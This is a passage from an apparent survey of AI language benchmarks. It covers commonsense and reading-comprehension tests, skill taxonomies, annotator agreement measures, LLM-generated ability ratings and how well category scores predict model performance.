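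They also removed the opening text and left only the possible answers. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B on HellaSwag and three other tests. PIQA has questions about practical physical tasks, Global PIQA extends it to many languages, and Winogrande has questions about what an ambiguous word or phrase refers to.

| Test | Guessing | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
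| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| Global PIQA (English) | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% |
| Winogrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% |

These scores show that many items don't test whether an answer fits the situation described. Winogrande is the exception, although Gemma did little better than guessing on it even when given the question. The scores don't prove that the model lacks common sense, since recognizing that a list of four vinyls is silly takes some.

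Repairing the items is worthwhile but may not make the scores more informative. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared four commonsense tests with revised versions, including a filtered HellaSwag. Three of the revisions ranked 23 models in much the same order as the originals did, and none was reliably better at predicting results on eight other tasks.

Desai and colleagues found that the labels of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks did not match how their scores correlated. Social IQa was not clearly better than the other commonsense tests at predicting scores on social tasks. Across all the tests, pairs with the same label correlated less strongly than pairs with different labels. The models were older and had downloadable weights, and some of the tasks had fewer than 100 items, so the result doesn't rule out a separate social ability.

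### What recent models get wrong

Tests of recent models suggest that they often have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions in 20 categories, each named after a trap. One question asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there too. Any model that can explain car rental could state this, so describing the item as "knows that a returned object must be present" would correctly identify the knowledge it requires but not what makes it hard.

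The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%. Questions like the one about the rental car were among the hardest, with an average of 40%, or about 53% without GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, two older models that scored zero. Questions about what someone can see from a given position were also among the hardest. Questions about exponential growth were the easiest, at 95%.

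With five questions per category, a single question is worth 20 points, so any ranking of the categories is rough. Tang took many of the traps from known failures of AI models, so the scores are a poor measure of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Three of the questions were never answered correctly by any model, and because the questions were not formally tested on people, it is hard to tell whether the models share a blind spot or the answer key is wrong. Stronger models have since come out.

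### Whose common sense

GLUE's diagnostic set treats common sense as knowledge that most people can be expected to have, whatever their culture or education. That is reasonable for knowledge about falling objects, but much less so for knowledge about gifts and weddings. LoBue and Yates had already included a small category for cultural knowledge. Their example, that a half-hour drive is near, would puzzle someone who lives where few people have cars.

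*Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) tested how much commonsense knowledge varies within one country. The researchers asked five people in each of five regions of India 611 questions about everyday life, and recorded an answer for a region if at least four of the five agreed. Asked for the most common gift to new parents, people in the North said jewellery, those in the South said bangles, and those in the East and West said clothes. All five regions had a recorded answer for 132 questions, and they gave the same answer to 52 of these (39.4%).

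Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that cultural common sense in India is mostly regional, but their results suggest that it may also vary within regions. For the other 479 questions, at least one region had no stored answer because its five participants disagreed. Five people are too few to represent a region, and the strict matching rule treated "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. Still, a developer who stores one "Indian" answer to such questions will often mark a sensible answer wrong.

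When a question named a region, the eight models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave fully correct answers only 13% to 21% of the time. Most of their other answers were partly correct, and counting those as half right gave every model a score of about 50%. When a question named no region and the options came from different regions, the models chose answers from Central and North India 30% to 40% more often than they would have if they had chosen evenly. An overall score for "Indian culture" would not show this preference.

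Other tests cover smaller areas, such as the one for eleven Indonesian provinces that *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) describes. *Global PIQA* (2025) uses a broader definition of common sense that includes physical properties, social customs and even the locations of cities. It marks an item as culturally specific if the answer varies between regions or languages, as it might for traffic rules. This separates the item from those that have one right answer everywhere. Because the right answer to a culturally specific item depends on who supplied it, a description of the test needs to name those people as well as the kind of knowledge tested.

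## Taxonomies of reading-comprehension skills

A reader who knows the grammar, the words and the background facts still has to put a passage together. For example:

*Nadia left her wet boots beside the hot stove overnight. By morning the leather had cracked. She walked to work in her brother's.*

A test might ask why Nadia, a character in a passage, wore her brother's boots. The correct answer is that hers had cracked. Developers can describe this question by listing the skills a reader uses to get from the passage to the answer, such as working out that "she" is Nadia. They can also start from what a reader should know after reading the passage, including things nobody would think to ask about, and treat the question as checking one part of that knowledge.

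### Skills that a question requires

Sugawara, Kido and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension*, defined 13 skills and labelled 100 questions from each of six reading tests with the skills each question needed. The table gives the percentage of questions that needed each skill in three of the tests: MCTest (simple stories for children), SQuAD, and QA4MRE (expert-written questions about technical documents).

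| Skill | What the reader has to do | MCTest | SQuAD | QA4MRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object tracking | Follow several things at once, including sets and their members | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Calculate or use statistics | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Coreference resolution | Match expressions for the same thing, such as a name and a pronoun | 49 | 13 | 32 |
| Logical reasoning | Handle conditionals, quantifiers, negation and transitivity | 2 | 0 | 15 |
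| Analogy | Understand metaphors and similar figures of speech | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Causal relation | Follow a cause marked by a word such as "why" or "because" | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Spatiotemporal relation | Relate things or events in space or time | 9 | 2 | 26 |
| Ellipsis | Supply what the text omits | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Bridging | Draw an inference from grammar or word meanings | 26 | 42 | 69 |
| Elaboration | Draw an inference from general knowledge | 8 | 13 | 60 |
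| Meta-knowledge | Use knowledge about the writer, reader or genre, for instance to name the main character | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Schematic clause relation | Understand coordinate and subordinate clauses | 40 | 28 | 52 |
| Punctuation | Interpret brackets, dashes, quotation marks and so on | 1 | 24 | 34 |

Answering the question about Nadia takes at least five of these skills. The reader has to find a cause to answer "why" (causal relation), recognize that "she" refers to Nadia (coreference), and supply the missing word "boots" after "her brother's" (ellipsis). The reader also has to connect "the leather" with the boots (bridging) and know that people avoid walking to work in cracked boots (elaboration).

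Four annotators labelled the questions. They saw the passage, question and answer together, picked out the sentences a reader needs, and then chose the skills. On a sample of 62 questions, they agreed 90.1% of the time. This figure may include agreement that a skill is not needed. If so, it is less impressive, because most questions need only a few skills, and annotators who assigned each skill at random, as often as it occurs in the six tests, would agree about 79% of the time.

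Because the annotators already knew the answer, their labels describe how the passage supports it but not the work of finding the relevant sentences. This omission matters much more for a novel than for a short paragraph.

### Hard texts and hard questions

Sugawara and colleagues also measured how hard the texts are to read. They used ten measures from research on readability, such as word length, sentence length and the share of words on a list of academic vocabulary. As a more intuitive summary they added the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

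0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The passage about Nadia has 23 words, 3 sentences and 31 syllables, which gives a grade level of 3.3. The table compares the six tests, counting only the sentences a reader needs for the answer.

| Test | Texts | Grade level | Average number of skills per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA4MRE | Technical documents | 15.0 | 3.25 |
| Who-did-What | News | 15.3 | 2.43 |
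| NewsQA | News | 12.6 | 1.99 |
| MCTest | Children's stories | 3.6 | 1.56 |
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 14.7 | 1.28 |
| MS MARCO | Web pages | 12.1 | 1.19 |

SQuAD's sentences are about eleven grade levels harder to read than MCTest's, but its questions need slightly fewer skills. In one SQuAD item about the Methodist Church, the question repeats nearly the whole sentence that contains the answer, so a reader can find the answer without understanding much about the subject. Across all 600 questions in the study, the correlations between the number of skills a question needs and the readability measures ranged from 0.025 to 0.416. Sugawara and colleagues conclude that hard-to-read texts don't necessarily have hard questions, and that developers can write hard questions about easy texts.

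Sentence length had the highest of these correlations, which may be partly because long sentences tend to have more clauses and punctuation, and the list counts both as skills. "Difficulty" here means only the number of skills a question requires, so interpreting a bracket counts as much as applying general knowledge. The study is good evidence that grade level is a poor guide to what a question requires, but weaker evidence about which questions systems will get wrong.

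### Problems that skill labels can hide

A question can have accurate skill labels and still be a bad test item. Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues therefore labelled more than skills in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards* (2020). Their labels cover the type of answer, whether the stored answer is right, the reasoning and background knowledge the question needs, and how the question's wording differs from the passage's. They took some of the reasoning categories from work on science questions and some of the linguistic ones from GLUE's diagnostic set.

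One researcher used the framework to label 50 questions from each of six tests, and a second relabelled a fifth of the 300. The F1 between the two sets of labels was 0.82.

The researchers marked 34% of the stored answers in MS MARCO as debatable, along with 32% in NewsQA and 28% in MultiRC. They marked others as wrong. For example, one question is about how long to cook six pounds of pork, and the recommended time in the passage is 25 minutes per pound. The stored answer is that the question is unanswerable, so a system that multiplies and answers 150 minutes gets no credit.

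The passages also had few words that change a sentence's meaning but barely change how it looks. In an example from Schlegel and colleagues, a passage reports a 42-yard touchdown by Brady and then adds that he "almost scored" one of 50 yards. A system that overlooks "almost" will give the wrong length for the longest touchdown. The only such words they found in the 300 questions were negations, in 4% of the sample for two tests and 2% for a third. High scores on these tests are therefore little evidence that a system reads such words correctly.

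Other questions contain clues that let a system skip a step. One item in HotpotQA, a test designed to make systems combine facts from several passages, asks for the 2010 population of the city 2.1 miles southwest of Marietta Air Force Station. A person would first identify the city as Smyrna, then look up its population. But only one sentence in the accompanying passages mentions "2010", and it contains the answer. A system could therefore find the answer without identifying the city, even though a label such as "combines two facts" would correctly describe how a careful person reads the item.

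To see how common surface clues are, Schlegel and colleagues trained a simple program to pick out the relevant sentences from their position and the words they share with the question. Its F1 ranged from 0.11 on MS MARCO to 0.66 on DROP. These scores show how much the clues help in finding the relevant sentences, not how many questions a system could answer without understanding them. DROP questions, for example, often require arithmetic after the right sentences are found.

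### What a reader should know afterwards

*To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) objects to starting from skills at all. Developers usually choose skills because they seem difficult, which the paper compares to training as a sprinter by copying the hardest-looking exercises in the gym. Some of them will help, but they weren't chosen by working out what a sprinter needs. Question writers also tend to skip whatever seems obvious. Few would ask whether Nadia, a character in a story, is wearing her own boots on the way to work, but a system that would answer yes has misunderstood the story.

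Dunietz and colleagues propose that developers first decide what information a system should get from a kind of text, based on how people will use the system. They chose stories because many applications involve them. A legal aid tool, for example, has to follow a client's account of a dispute. Psychologists have found that readers of stories attend mainly to time, place, causes and motives, so Dunietz and colleagues propose a group of questions about each. The table applies these questions to Nadia and to the paper's own story, in which a dog called Rover runs outside on a rainy day, barks when he feels the rain, and runs straight back in.

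| Group | What the reader should know | Rover | Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where people and things are at each point | Rover is in the yard until he runs inside | Her own boots are not on her feet when she walks to work |
| Temporal | What happens, in what order, and how long each state lasts | It is still raining at the end | The leather cracks before she leaves for work |
| Causal | How events and states bring about others | Rover feels rain because he has gone outside (invented) | The leather cracked because it dried out too close to the heat |
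| Motivational | How beliefs, desires and emotions lead to actions | Rover runs inside because he would rather not get rained on | She wears her brother's boots because hers are no longer fit to walk in |

"Why" questions have many reasonable answers, so Dunietz and colleagues specify what a full answer contains. A full answer explains why something happened rather than some alternative. For example, Rover ran inside rather than staying put because running inside would put him indoors, being indoors would keep the rain off him, and he prefers not to be rained on. Each step depends on facts from the story (Rover is outside) and on general knowledge (most dogs dislike rain). Annotators can always add another step, such as that dogs dislike getting wet. In a trial with five annotators and twelve stories, the annotators mostly agreed on the causes but divided the explanations into steps differently.

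The two approaches describe the question about Nadia quite differently. It needs causal relation, coreference, ellipsis, bridging and elaboration according to the list of skills, but only asks for one motive according to the four groups. If the passage had instead said, "Nadia wore her brother's boots because her own had cracked," the reader would no longer have to work out what "she" or "the leather" refers to. Several of the skill labels would then disappear, but the motive would be the same.

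Skill labels are therefore more useful for explaining why a system fails on a particular wording, while the four groups are better for finding gaps in a test. If every question about Nadia is about her motives, the developers can see that they have not tested a system on where her boots are. Dunietz and colleagues present the four groups as a minimum, which leaves out things such as the message of a story, and designed them only for stories. A lease, for example, has few characters with motives, and a tenant would want to know who has to pay for what.

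### A small test on two stories

To test whether systems of the time had this kind of understanding, the researchers wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE, a test based on English-learning materials for Chinese pupils. Most questions came in pairs that asked for the same information in different words. The researchers gave the questions to XLNet, a leading language model of 2019, and to two colleagues without technical degrees.

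| | XLNet | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 37% | 96% | 15% |
| All wordings of a question right | 20% | 93% | 4% |

If XLNet's answers to the two wordings were unrelated, it would get both right about 0.37² ≈ 14% of the time. It actually got both right 20% of the time, which is not much higher, so a correct answer to one wording was only weak evidence that XLNet would answer the other correctly.

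XLNet had scored about 82% on RACE. The wrong answers may explain part of the drop to 37%, because the researchers wrote them to resemble the passage or the right answer. Two stories are also a very small sample. The experiment shows that a good score on RACE did not guarantee that a system could answer basic questions about a RACE story, but it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the content of the questions and how much from the trickier options. Newer models have also had trouble with the temporal part of stories. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) used materials from experiments on human readers to test what models infer from verb forms that present an event as finished or ongoing. The models' comprehension was weaker than the researchers expected, and no model gave human-like responses on every measure.

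### Separating skill from format

Descriptions of reading tests often name only the form of the answer, not the skills or content tested. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021), a survey of more than two hundred datasets, argues that format, domain (the kind of material the texts come from) and reasoning skills are separate dimensions, and that developers should describe each.

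The survey's main objection to treating format as the task is that datasets with the same format can pose very different problems. In "extractive question answering", a system copies its answer from a text. One such dataset may require finding a date that the text states outright, while another requires comparing two documents. A researcher who reports progress on extractive question answering has therefore described the form of the system's answers, but not what the system has learned to do. The same information can also be tested in many formats. To test for Einstein's year of birth, a researcher can have the system copy the year from a text, choose it from a list, write it freely or say whether he was born in 1880.

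"Question answering" is sometimes only a format, since almost any task can be phrased as a question, such as "What is the sentiment of this review?" Rogers and colleagues suggest checking how easily one could replace the questions with meaningless codes. If every item asks for the sentiment of a review, "task 1" would work just as well, because the system can ignore the wording. A code could not replace the question about Nadia's boots, because the system has to understand that question to answer it. Many datasets fall in between, such as those whose questions all fit a few dozen templates like "When was this person born?"

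A test's format limits which skills it can cover. For example, a system that can only copy words from the passage can't comment on the author's intentions unless the passage states them. Listing format and skills separately lets readers notice such limits.

Rogers and colleagues propose five dimensions for classifying skills, and every question has a position on each. The last column describes the question about Nadia.

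| Dimension | What it covers | Why did Nadia wear her brother's boots? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | How the evidence supports the answer | The answer is the best explanation, but the passage does not strictly entail it |
| Retrieval | Whether an answer exists, and where to look for it | In the passage, with help from general knowledge |
| Interpreting input | Understanding and working with words and numbers | "She", "the leather" and "her brother's" |
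| World modelling | Keeping track of places, times, causes, motives and beliefs | A motive |
| Multi-step reasoning | Combining several facts or skills | Combines the second and third sentences |

Both earlier descriptions fit within this scheme. Most of the linguistic skills that Sugawara and colleagues describe belong under interpreting input, and the four groups of questions about stories belong under world modelling, which also includes what each character believes.

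Rogers and colleagues warn that labels of this kind, including their own, assume that models and people answer a question in the same way. But a model may use a shortcut, as in the hypothetical picture test where the word "giraffe" gave away the answer, so whether a question requires a skill also depends on the rest of the dataset. Even two training runs of the same model may solve the same question in different ways.

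### Recent tests of longer texts

Several newer tests are built from a set of skills defined before the questions are written. For *MRCEval*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) defined 13 reading skills, then used language models to write and select about 2,100 multiple-choice questions that cover them. After testing 28 models, they concluded that reading comprehension was still a significant challenge. NovelQA, which *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes, has 2,305 questions about 89 novels. Each question has one label for its complexity, such as whether the answer requires combining several pieces of evidence, and another for its subject, such as a character, a relationship or the plot.

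For stories, the list of possible content is much longer than the four groups suggest. Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025), in *NarraBench*, used narrative theory to define 50 tasks. These cover events and characters, but also the narrator's perspective and style, the order in which the text reveals information, and the social context of the storytelling. They reviewed 78 existing benchmarks and estimated that these cover only about 27% of the tasks well. Half of the 78 had no available data. Style, perspective and suspense were among the areas with almost no tests, perhaps because many of these questions have no single right answer. Two careful readers may disagree about how suspenseful a chapter is, so a test that stores one answer would mark one of them wrong.

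*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on long documents, from news and literature to code. Its 1,500 items, in English and Chinese, cover 25 tasks in 11 groups, with texts of up to about 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The 2025 models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73.4, 72.6 and 69.9 respectively.

On average, the main models in the study scored above 80 at finding passages and putting events in order, but below 49 at finding contradictions and tracking long dialogues. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The metric for ordering is the share of pairs in the right order, so a random order would score about 50. The metric for contradictions is F1, and random guesses among thousands of sentences would score close to zero.

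It is more reliable to compare tasks that depend on one part of a document with tasks that depend on the whole document, because nearly all of the 11 groups use the same metric for both. Models scored 7 to 11 points lower when they needed the whole document. Length alone mattered much less for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 74.5 on the shortest texts and 71.8 on the longest.

A newer result for fiction suggests that finding the evidence can be harder than understanding it. *Narrative World Model* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 176 questions that each require evidence from several chapters. The model answered all of them correctly when given only the relevant chapters, but 85.2% when given every chapter up to the question's point in the story, typically about 80,000 tokens. The extra chapters therefore probably caused most of its errors. Labels that leave out the search for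 evidence, such as Sugawara and colleagues', would not reveal this difficulty.

Models do much worse when they have to learn something new from a text and then apply it. *CL-bench* (2026) gives them material they are unlikely to have seen in training, with tasks in four categories, such as applying a system of rules or carrying out a procedure. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of CL-bench's 1,899 tasks. But a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its requirements, of which there are almost 17 on average. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks.

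## Labelling items by skill and checking the labels

Readers can learn something about a test from a list of skills only if the test's developers label particular items with those skills and check that the labels are right. Suppose the developers of the imaginary test of meal sentences want to report how well a system handles negation. They first need a definition that two people would apply in the same way, such as "An item requires negation if ignoring a word like *not*, *no* or *never* would change the correct answer." Under this definition, deciding whether *Ed didn't eat a burrito* entails *Ed ate a burrito* requires negation. Deciding whether *Ed, who doesn't like rain, ate a burrito* entails *Ed ate a burrito* does not, even though the first sentence contains *doesn't*.

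The developers also have to choose how narrow the categories should be. A category for all function words would mix negation with quantity words, so the developers couldn't tell from a low score what to fix. A category for *never* before a verb of eating is precise, but the test may have only two such items.

At least two people then label the items, or a sample of them, without seeing each other's labels or any system's answers. The developers measure how well the labels agree, rewrite the definitions that caused disagreement, and test the new definitions on fresh items. They can then report a score for each category.

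### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators choose the same label, but it can be misleading when a skill is rare. In this invented example, two annotators mark whether each of 100 items tests negation and whether it tests knowledge of which foods are kinds of other foods.

| | Negation | Kinds of food |
|---|---|---|
| Both say the item needs it | 5 | 45 |
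| Only the first annotator does | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second annotator does | 5 | 5 |
| Neither does | 85 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| κ | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Each annotator marks 10 of the 100 items for negation. If they placed these marks at random, both would say yes on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of items and no on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, the version of κ for two annotators, is therefore

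κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

For kinds of food, each annotator marks half the items, so chance agreement is only 50% and κ is 0.80.

At least one annotator marked 15 items for negation, but both marked only 5 of them, so the negation score would depend heavily on whose labels the developers used. For kinds of food, both marked 45 of the 55 items that at least one had marked. No value of κ is good enough for every purpose, and developers should publish these counts along with it. Annotators can also agree on a wrong label, for example if both overlook the word *hardly*.

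Wrong labels tend to make differences between categories look smaller. Suppose a system correctly answers 50% of the items that test negation and 90% of the others. If a fifth of the items labelled "negation" don't test it, the system's negation score will be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

Even with perfect labels, a category with few items gives an unstable score. For a system whose true accuracy is 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 25 points with 10 items, 8 points with 100 and 2.5 points with 1,000. Comparing many categories makes the problem worse. If a test has 20 categories of 25 items each, the best and worst category scores will typically differ by about 30 points even if the system is equally good at all of them. Before calling the lowest score a weakness, developers should test the system on new items from that category.

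### Labels written by a language model

LoBue and Yates found that labelling 108 entailment items by hand took more than three months. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) instead had GPT-4o label about 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks. GPT-4o solved each item step by step and named the skill used in each step at several levels of detail, such as "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". Working from a solution helps because the question alone often doesn't reveal which skills it needs.

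This produced about 128,000 different labels, but only 278 applied to at least 100 items. Narrow labels are more informative, while broad ones give more reliable scores.

To check the labels, the researchers mixed them with an equal number of unrelated skills and asked three language models which were relevant to the item. The models marked 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels as relevant, and people who checked a smaller sample agreed with the models' answers 92.8% of the time. The labels were about as good for items that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, which is useful because hard items are often the most interesting to label. However, this check can't detect a skill missing from the list, and a skill can be relevant to an item without being necessary to answer it.

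The skill labels showed differences between models that their overall scores did not. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4% of each other, but Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested whether such differences hold for new items. They gave each item to the model that had done best on other items with the same skills, and overall accuracy rose by about 3%. This is some evidence that the labels are useful. But some of those other items came from the same benchmark, so part of the gain may come from knowing which model does best on that benchmark rather than which model has the skills.

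### Rating how much an item demands

A label that only records whether an item needs arithmetic is the same for 2 + 2 and a page of accounts. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) therefore rate how much of each ability an item demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. The ADELE blog post on why factor analyses disagree comes from the same project. *Nature* published a later version in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, but the figures here come from the 2025 version.

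| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention and search; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life; applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
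| Other demands (2) | How unusual the item is; how much time a competent person would need |

For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away could rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The scale for time covers items that are hard only because they are long. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. A nineteenth measure is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

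Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three example items for each. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings.

Five people also rated a sample. Zhou and colleagues measured their agreement with an index called r_WG, which compares the variance of the ratings with the variance expected if people chose levels at random:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance of random ratings)

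With six equally likely levels, random ratings have a variance of 35/12 ≈ 2.9. Ratings of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 have a variance of 0.5, which gives an r_WG of 0.83, also the average across the 18 scales. High values are easier to get on scales where most items rate 0, such as modelling other minds, because people who always answered 0 would agree perfectly without reading anything.

The five people then used a structured consensus procedure to settle on a single rating for each item. GPT-4o's agreement with these ratings averaged 0.86, but the paper calls this r_WG in one place and a rank correlation in another. The difference matters because a rank correlation would be 1 even if GPT-4o rated every item one level too high.

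### From ratings to an ability profile

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the items on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. They calculate the model's accuracy at each level of that demand and fit the same kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, with the level of demand in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Repeating this for all 18 scales gives the model's ability profile.

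For instance, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and an average accuracy of 62% on the selected items. Copying the hardest items 500 times would lower the average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the accuracy at each level wouldn't change. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike the abilities in Desai and colleagues' analysis, which derived each item's difficulty from the models' own answers.

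An ability estimate can partly reflect other abilities, because the selection removes items that place a higher demand on another ability but keeps those that place an equal demand on it. A model may fail a level 5 science item because the item also requires level 5 logic.

For each model, the researchers also trained a predictor, called an assessor, to estimate the chance of success on an item from its 18 ratings and how guessable it is. On items from familiar tasks, the assessor distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, which included specially trained language models, and its probabilities were considerably more accurate. It did substantially better than the alternatives on tasks and benchmarks not used in its training. An average score can't predict which items a model will get right. DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, implies the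 same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest.

### What the ratings reveal about benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues say a benchmark should be sensitive, with enough items at every level of the ability it is meant to measure, and specific, with no demands on other abilities. Many of the 20 benchmarks failed at least one standard. TempReason, a test of reasoning about time, and TruthQuest, a set of logic puzzles, each target a single area but often have high demands in others. TimeQA, TimeDial and a collection of questions from the GRE and GMAT admission tests have low demands throughout, so they can't be used to find the limits of a strong model's abilities.

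A written test can't fully meet the standard for specificity, because any question in words requires some verbal comprehension. A more practical aim is to keep demands on skills other than the target well below the abilities of the models being tested. For example, models with a verbal comprehension level of 4 will rarely fail a question because it requires level 1.

*Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to choose a small set of items that can stand in for a larger benchmark.

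### Removing an ability from a model

A rating describes what an item appears to require, but a model may answer in some other way. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) damaged models to try to find out which abilities the models use to answer. They defined ten abilities, including quantitative reasoning and contextual recall (remembering details from a passage), and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten experts who saw a sample of the questions picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time.

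For each ability, the researchers estimated which of a model's parameters mattered most for answering its questions. They set the top 1.024% of the parameters in one type of layer to zero, then ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. The Ability Impact Score is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that it lost:

(P − P′) / (P − P₀)

Here P is the original model's accuracy, P′ is the damaged model's accuracy, and P₀ is the accuracy of guessing. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and NQ-Open contains factual questions with no passage to read. Guessing scores zero on both. The impact scores follow from the published accuracies.

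| Ability removed | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K impact | NQ-Open accuracy | NQ-Open impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | | 17.9% | |
| Quantitative reasoning | 74.2% | 0.04 | 13.6% | 0.24 |
| Contextual recall | 73.5% | 0.05 | 12.0% | 0.33 |

Removing quantitative reasoning from the model lowered its score by about 3 points on GSM8K, a smaller drop than one would expect on a mathematics benchmark, and by 4 on NQ-Open, which has little to do with calculation. Removing contextual recall also did more damage on NQ-Open than on GSM8K, although NQ-Open has no passages to recall. The most likely explanation is that the deleted parameters serve several purposes, and that damaging almost any of them disturbs a small model's memory for facts.

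The method barely connects mathematics problems with quantitative reasoning, which casts doubt on its more surprising results. For example, Kim and colleagues report that LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depends more on temporal and commonsense reasoning than on deduction. That may be true, but the method's result is weak evidence for it.

### Whether human categories fit a model

People devised all these categories, and the main objection to them is that a model's abilities may divide differently or hardly at all. Annotators could agree perfectly on which sentences about meals mention fruit, but that wouldn't make understanding those sentences a separate ability. Desai and colleagues found that treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities barely improved their predictions, which supports the objection.

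Desai and colleagues labelled whole benchmarks, based mainly on what the developers said they measured, and they describe many of the labels as fairly high-level. If a reasoning benchmark also requires a lot of knowledge, its scores may correlate with those of knowledge benchmarks even when reasoning and knowledge are distinct abilities. Labelling individual items allows a fairer test of whether they are distinct.

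The best reply to the objection is to check whether the categories help predict a model's success on new items. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2. One item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on those scales, and another has demands of 0, 1, 3 and 1. Both total 5, so a predictor given only the total will make the same prediction for both. A predictor given the demand in each category will predict that the model fails the first item, which demands more of the second ability than the model has, and passes the second item. If the categories don't divide the model's abilities, predictions based on them will be no better than those based on the total.

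Zhou and colleagues' success in predicting results on new benchmarks shows that their ratings contain information that carries over, but not that a model has 18 separate abilities. They expect a large part of the predictability to come from how unusual, long or guessable an item is, which can be measured without dividing up cognition. To show that a particular ability matters, researchers would have to leave out its ratings and see whether the predictions get worse.

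The differences between models are more direct evidence that the abilities are separate. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, whereas models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics, abstraction and modelling other minds. If all the scales measured one ability, greater size and reasoning training should each raise all of them. The study covered only 15 models from three families, so the pattern may partly reflect how their developers trained them.

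A category's name may be wrong even if its ratings predict results well. For example, ratings for modelling other minds might predict failure because the items with high ratings are mostly long dialogues. The ratings would still be useful for choosing a model, but a reader would be wrong to take a low score as evidence of poor social understanding.

### Ten abilities and one percentage

Sugawara and Tsugita recommend dividing language understanding into distinguishable abilities so that researchers make narrower claims. But a taxonomy can also widen claims, because a long list of abilities looks complete. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide general intelligence into ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll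 theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
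| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The framework describes tasks and gives examples rather than providing a dataset, and anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

GPT-5's 10 out of 10 for reading and writing shows how a category score can suggest a broader ability than its questions test. Reading comprehension accounts for 3 of these points, and one example question requires finding a battery's warranty period in a document. The framework's examples are all specific to English, and GPT-5 scored 72.6 on the long documents of LongBench Pro, so full marks do not mean that it has nothing left to learn about reading.

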